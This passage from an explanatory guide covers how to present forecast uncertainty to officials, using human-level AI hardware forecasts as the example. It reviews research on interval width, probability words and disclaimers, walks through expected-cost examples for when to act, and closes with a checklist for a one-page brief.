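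Under the rules of probability, a result with a wide interval should change someone's beliefs less than a result with a narrow one. The respondents adjusted too little for this difference, but the evidence is noisy, and only one of the three estimates that directly compared wide and narrow intervals was statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville also simulated a typical respondent's beliefs after six studies and found that the respondent's 95% interval would be 2.2 percentage points wide when it should be 3.2.

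The policymakers started out more certain than the researchers, despite being less familiar with the programmes. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to new evidence, so a forecaster can't assume that a technically trained reader will handle a wide interval correctly.

Respondents did take some account of the intervals. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided a small budget of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more. This is a sensible reaction, though Vivalt and Coville calculate that it would have been stronger if people had read the intervals correctly.

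A later experiment tested ways to describe precision better. Online participants bid tokens for study results of varying precision. An ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. Participants offered 22 and 17 when they saw 95% intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw sample sizes that conveyed the same precision, which is closer to the ideal but still far from it. They also paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that contained the same information, so many of them had probably misunderstood what the coverage level means.

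A hardware forecast has no sample size to report, but another of Vivalt and Coville's tests is easier to apply. Respondents estimating a temperature revised their answers more when they saw the middle half of a distribution as well as a confidence interval, so they used the extra information, though not necessarily correctly. When an official's decision depends on a particular year, stating the probability for that year is safer than leaving readers to work it out from the width of a range.

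For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They found that mayors and other officials would pay their own money to learn research findings, and changed their beliefs when they learned them.

Policymakers also tend to be too sure of what they believe. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Such an official could easily turn "a 59% chance that the hardware has already arrived" into "the hardware has arrived". It may help to print both the 59% chance that it has arrived and the 41% chance that it hasn't.

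### Probability words

Most readers don't interpret words such as "likely" as the IPCC's official scale defines them, even with the scale in front of them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the lowest and highest probabilities the IPCC could have meant in each.

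One group had no guidance, and another could look up the official scale at any time. The table shows how many people in each group gave a range entirely within the official one.

| Term and official meaning | Without the scale | With the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 3% | 6% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 5% | 8% |

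When people misread a probability phrase, most err toward 50%. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average.

Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of the more than 11,000 volunteers took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the numbers beside the words helped, and for the most extreme words it doubled the share of interpretations that matched the scale. But only a small minority had interpreted "very likely" correctly without the numbers, so many people must still have got it wrong with them.

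An official who reads that human-level hardware is "likely" by 2040 will probably assume a probability closer to 50% than the forecaster intended. Writing "a 75% chance by 2040" takes fewer words than explaining a scale that defines "likely". If an agency's rules require the word "likely", the number should go in the same sentence, because few people will look it up elsewhere.

### For and against disclaimers

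People who brief officials disagree about whether a disclaimer like the one AI Impacts added to its forecast helps.

The economist Charles Manski has long argued for admitting uncertainty. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak evidence or unsupported assumptions. One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress a single figure for a bill's effect on the budget over ten years, even when nobody can predict that effect precisely. Officials need to know that several outcomes are possible before they can prepare for them.

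Admitting uncertainty may also protect the forecaster. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) compared forecasts that gave a single probability with forecasts that gave a range. In hindsight, decision-makers tended to blame the forecaster less and consider the source more credible when the forecast gave a range.

The argument against a disclaimer is that readers can use it as an excuse to ignore a number they don't like. This has happened with climate change, where a few scientists delayed public concern by calling the science too uncertain to act on. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, social psychologist Lauren Howe mentions this history and describes the "confidence heuristic", the finding that people are usually most persuasive when they sound sure.

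A forecaster who admits doubt may also lose the official's attention to one who doesn't. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes how politicians can get into an "arms race" to appear more confident than one another. Forecasters who compete for attention have a similar incentive.

The experiments suggest that people's trust depends a lot on how the forecaster expresses doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people short texts about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some people saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a numerical range, and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives their average trust ratings, where higher numbers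 mean more trust.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal warning clearly reduced trust in the number, while the small drop for the numerical range was not statistically significant. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments, they found that numerical ranges reduced trust in the numbers slightly and verbal warnings reduced it almost four times as much. The same pattern appeared for immigration, a more divisive subject, regardless of people's views on it. In a fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate did not measurably change readers' trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

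Vaguer wording doesn't convey the uncertainty either. When van der Bles and colleagues added only the word "estimated" to a figure, people kept their trust but didn't notice that the figure was uncertain.

These were estimates of present facts, with fairly narrow ranges. The range for unemployment extended less than 5% either side of the estimate, whereas a hardware forecast can cover 70 years, so its effect on trust could be larger. Halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers noticed that the estimate was uncertain but not how uncertain, much like the officials in Vivalt and Coville's survey.

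Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) describes an experiment in which Howe and her colleagues showed 1,174 American adults predictions of sea level rise. Some read only that the sea would rise about four feet in a century. Others also read that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven, and the share with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in this group. Half of all respondents then read that storm surge could make the impacts worse in unpredictable ways. After that statement, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had seen only the single estimate.

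The storm-surge statement also describes an additional danger, so the admission of ignorance may not be the only reason for the lower trust. But both experiments suggest that people accept uncertainty more readily when it has limits. "We are not confident about these estimates" gives no limits, and it resembles the verbal warnings that reduced trust most.

A brief should therefore still admit the uncertainty, but replace the general warning with numbers, such as the chance of arrival by 2040 under each set of brain estimates. With 2025 prices, even the lower of these chances is 48%, so an official can no longer dismiss the forecast just because the forecasters are unsure.

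Lower trust can be appropriate. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who had never considered that a figure might be uncertain are right to trust it a little less once they know. Readers should trust a hardware date less than an unemployment rate. The forecaster wants them to discount the date by roughly the right amount and still use it.

### When a 30% chance is enough to act

Officials often need to act well before an event becomes more likely than not. Suppose that in December 2017 an agency could have spent $20 million on preparations that would have prevented a $100 million loss if human-level hardware already existed, and achieved nothing if it didn't. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that it did, so the preparations would have prevented an expected loss of $30 million, which is more than they cost.

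> Expected loss without preparation: 30% × $100 million = $30 million
>
> Cost of preparation: $20 million

The agency should have prepared. Preparation is worth its cost when the probability of the loss is higher than the cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Here that threshold is 20%. An official who saw only the reconstructed forecast's median, 2026, would probably have waited.

Waiting for the median date means waiting until the probability reaches 50%, which is the right policy only if preparing costs half as much as the loss. At a probability of 30%, a monitoring programme that costs 2% of the loss is easily worth paying for, but a reorganisation that costs 50% of it is not. If the agency could not recover from the loss, it should act at a lower probability than the ratio of cost to loss.

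Overlooking a forecast's condition can change the decision. Suppose the same agency is considering whether to prepare for AGI by 2039, at the same costs. Someone who overlooks the condition in the Forecasting Research Institute's result will use 25% and recommend preparing, but the overall probability is 20%, at which the agency would only just break even.

The hardware example also assumes that the hardware's arrival is enough to cause the loss. Officials usually worry about what AI will do, and human-level AI also requires the software. If the hardware leads to the loss only half the time, the probability of the loss is 15%. The expected loss is then $15 million, so the agency should not spend the $20 million.

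Printing a hardware forecast beside an AI forecast can stop officials from mistaking the first for the second. The forecast based on 2025 prices gives human-level hardware a 79% chance by 2040, while the institute's panel forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Both numbers could be reasonable, because AGI also depends on software and has a very demanding definition here.

An agency can sometimes do better by learning more before it decides. Suppose a month's study would have a 57% chance of lowering the 30% forecast to 15% and a 43% chance of raising it to 50%. The agency would prepare only if the forecast rose to 50%.

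> Expected cost with the study: 57% × $15 million + 43% × $20 million = about $17 million

This is almost $3 million less than the cost of preparing immediately, so the study is worth up to that amount. The calculation assumes that the loss does not occur during the month of the study. If the chance that it does is more than about 3%, the agency should prepare at once.

### A checklist for a one-page brief

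Forecasts can go out of date before an official reads them. In the same 2026 survey, the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. A brief based on those answers would have needed a correction the day it was published.

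Before sending a one-page brief on human-level hardware, the writer can check the following points.

1. The first sentence defines the event and makes clear that it is about the price of computing, not the arrival of human-level AI.
2. The date of the forecast and the date of the prices behind it are both at the top.
3. The main number is the probability by the year when the official would need to be ready, allowing for how long preparations take.
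4. The brief says whether that number includes the chance that the event has already happened.
5. Each condition appears in the same sentence as the number that depends on it, together with the condition's own probability.
6. Any range of dates has a coverage level, a median and the range for the middle half.
7. Any probability word has a number beside it.
8. The main doubt has a name and a size, such as the probability under each set of brain estimates, and the brief says that the main number already allows for it.
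9. The brief states how high the cost of preparing can be, as a share of the loss, before preparing stops being worthwhile.
10. The title contains no year.

The writer should then give the page to a colleague who hasn't seen the forecast, take it back after two minutes, and ask what will happen, by when, and with what probability. If the colleague answers with a single year, the writer should revise the page.
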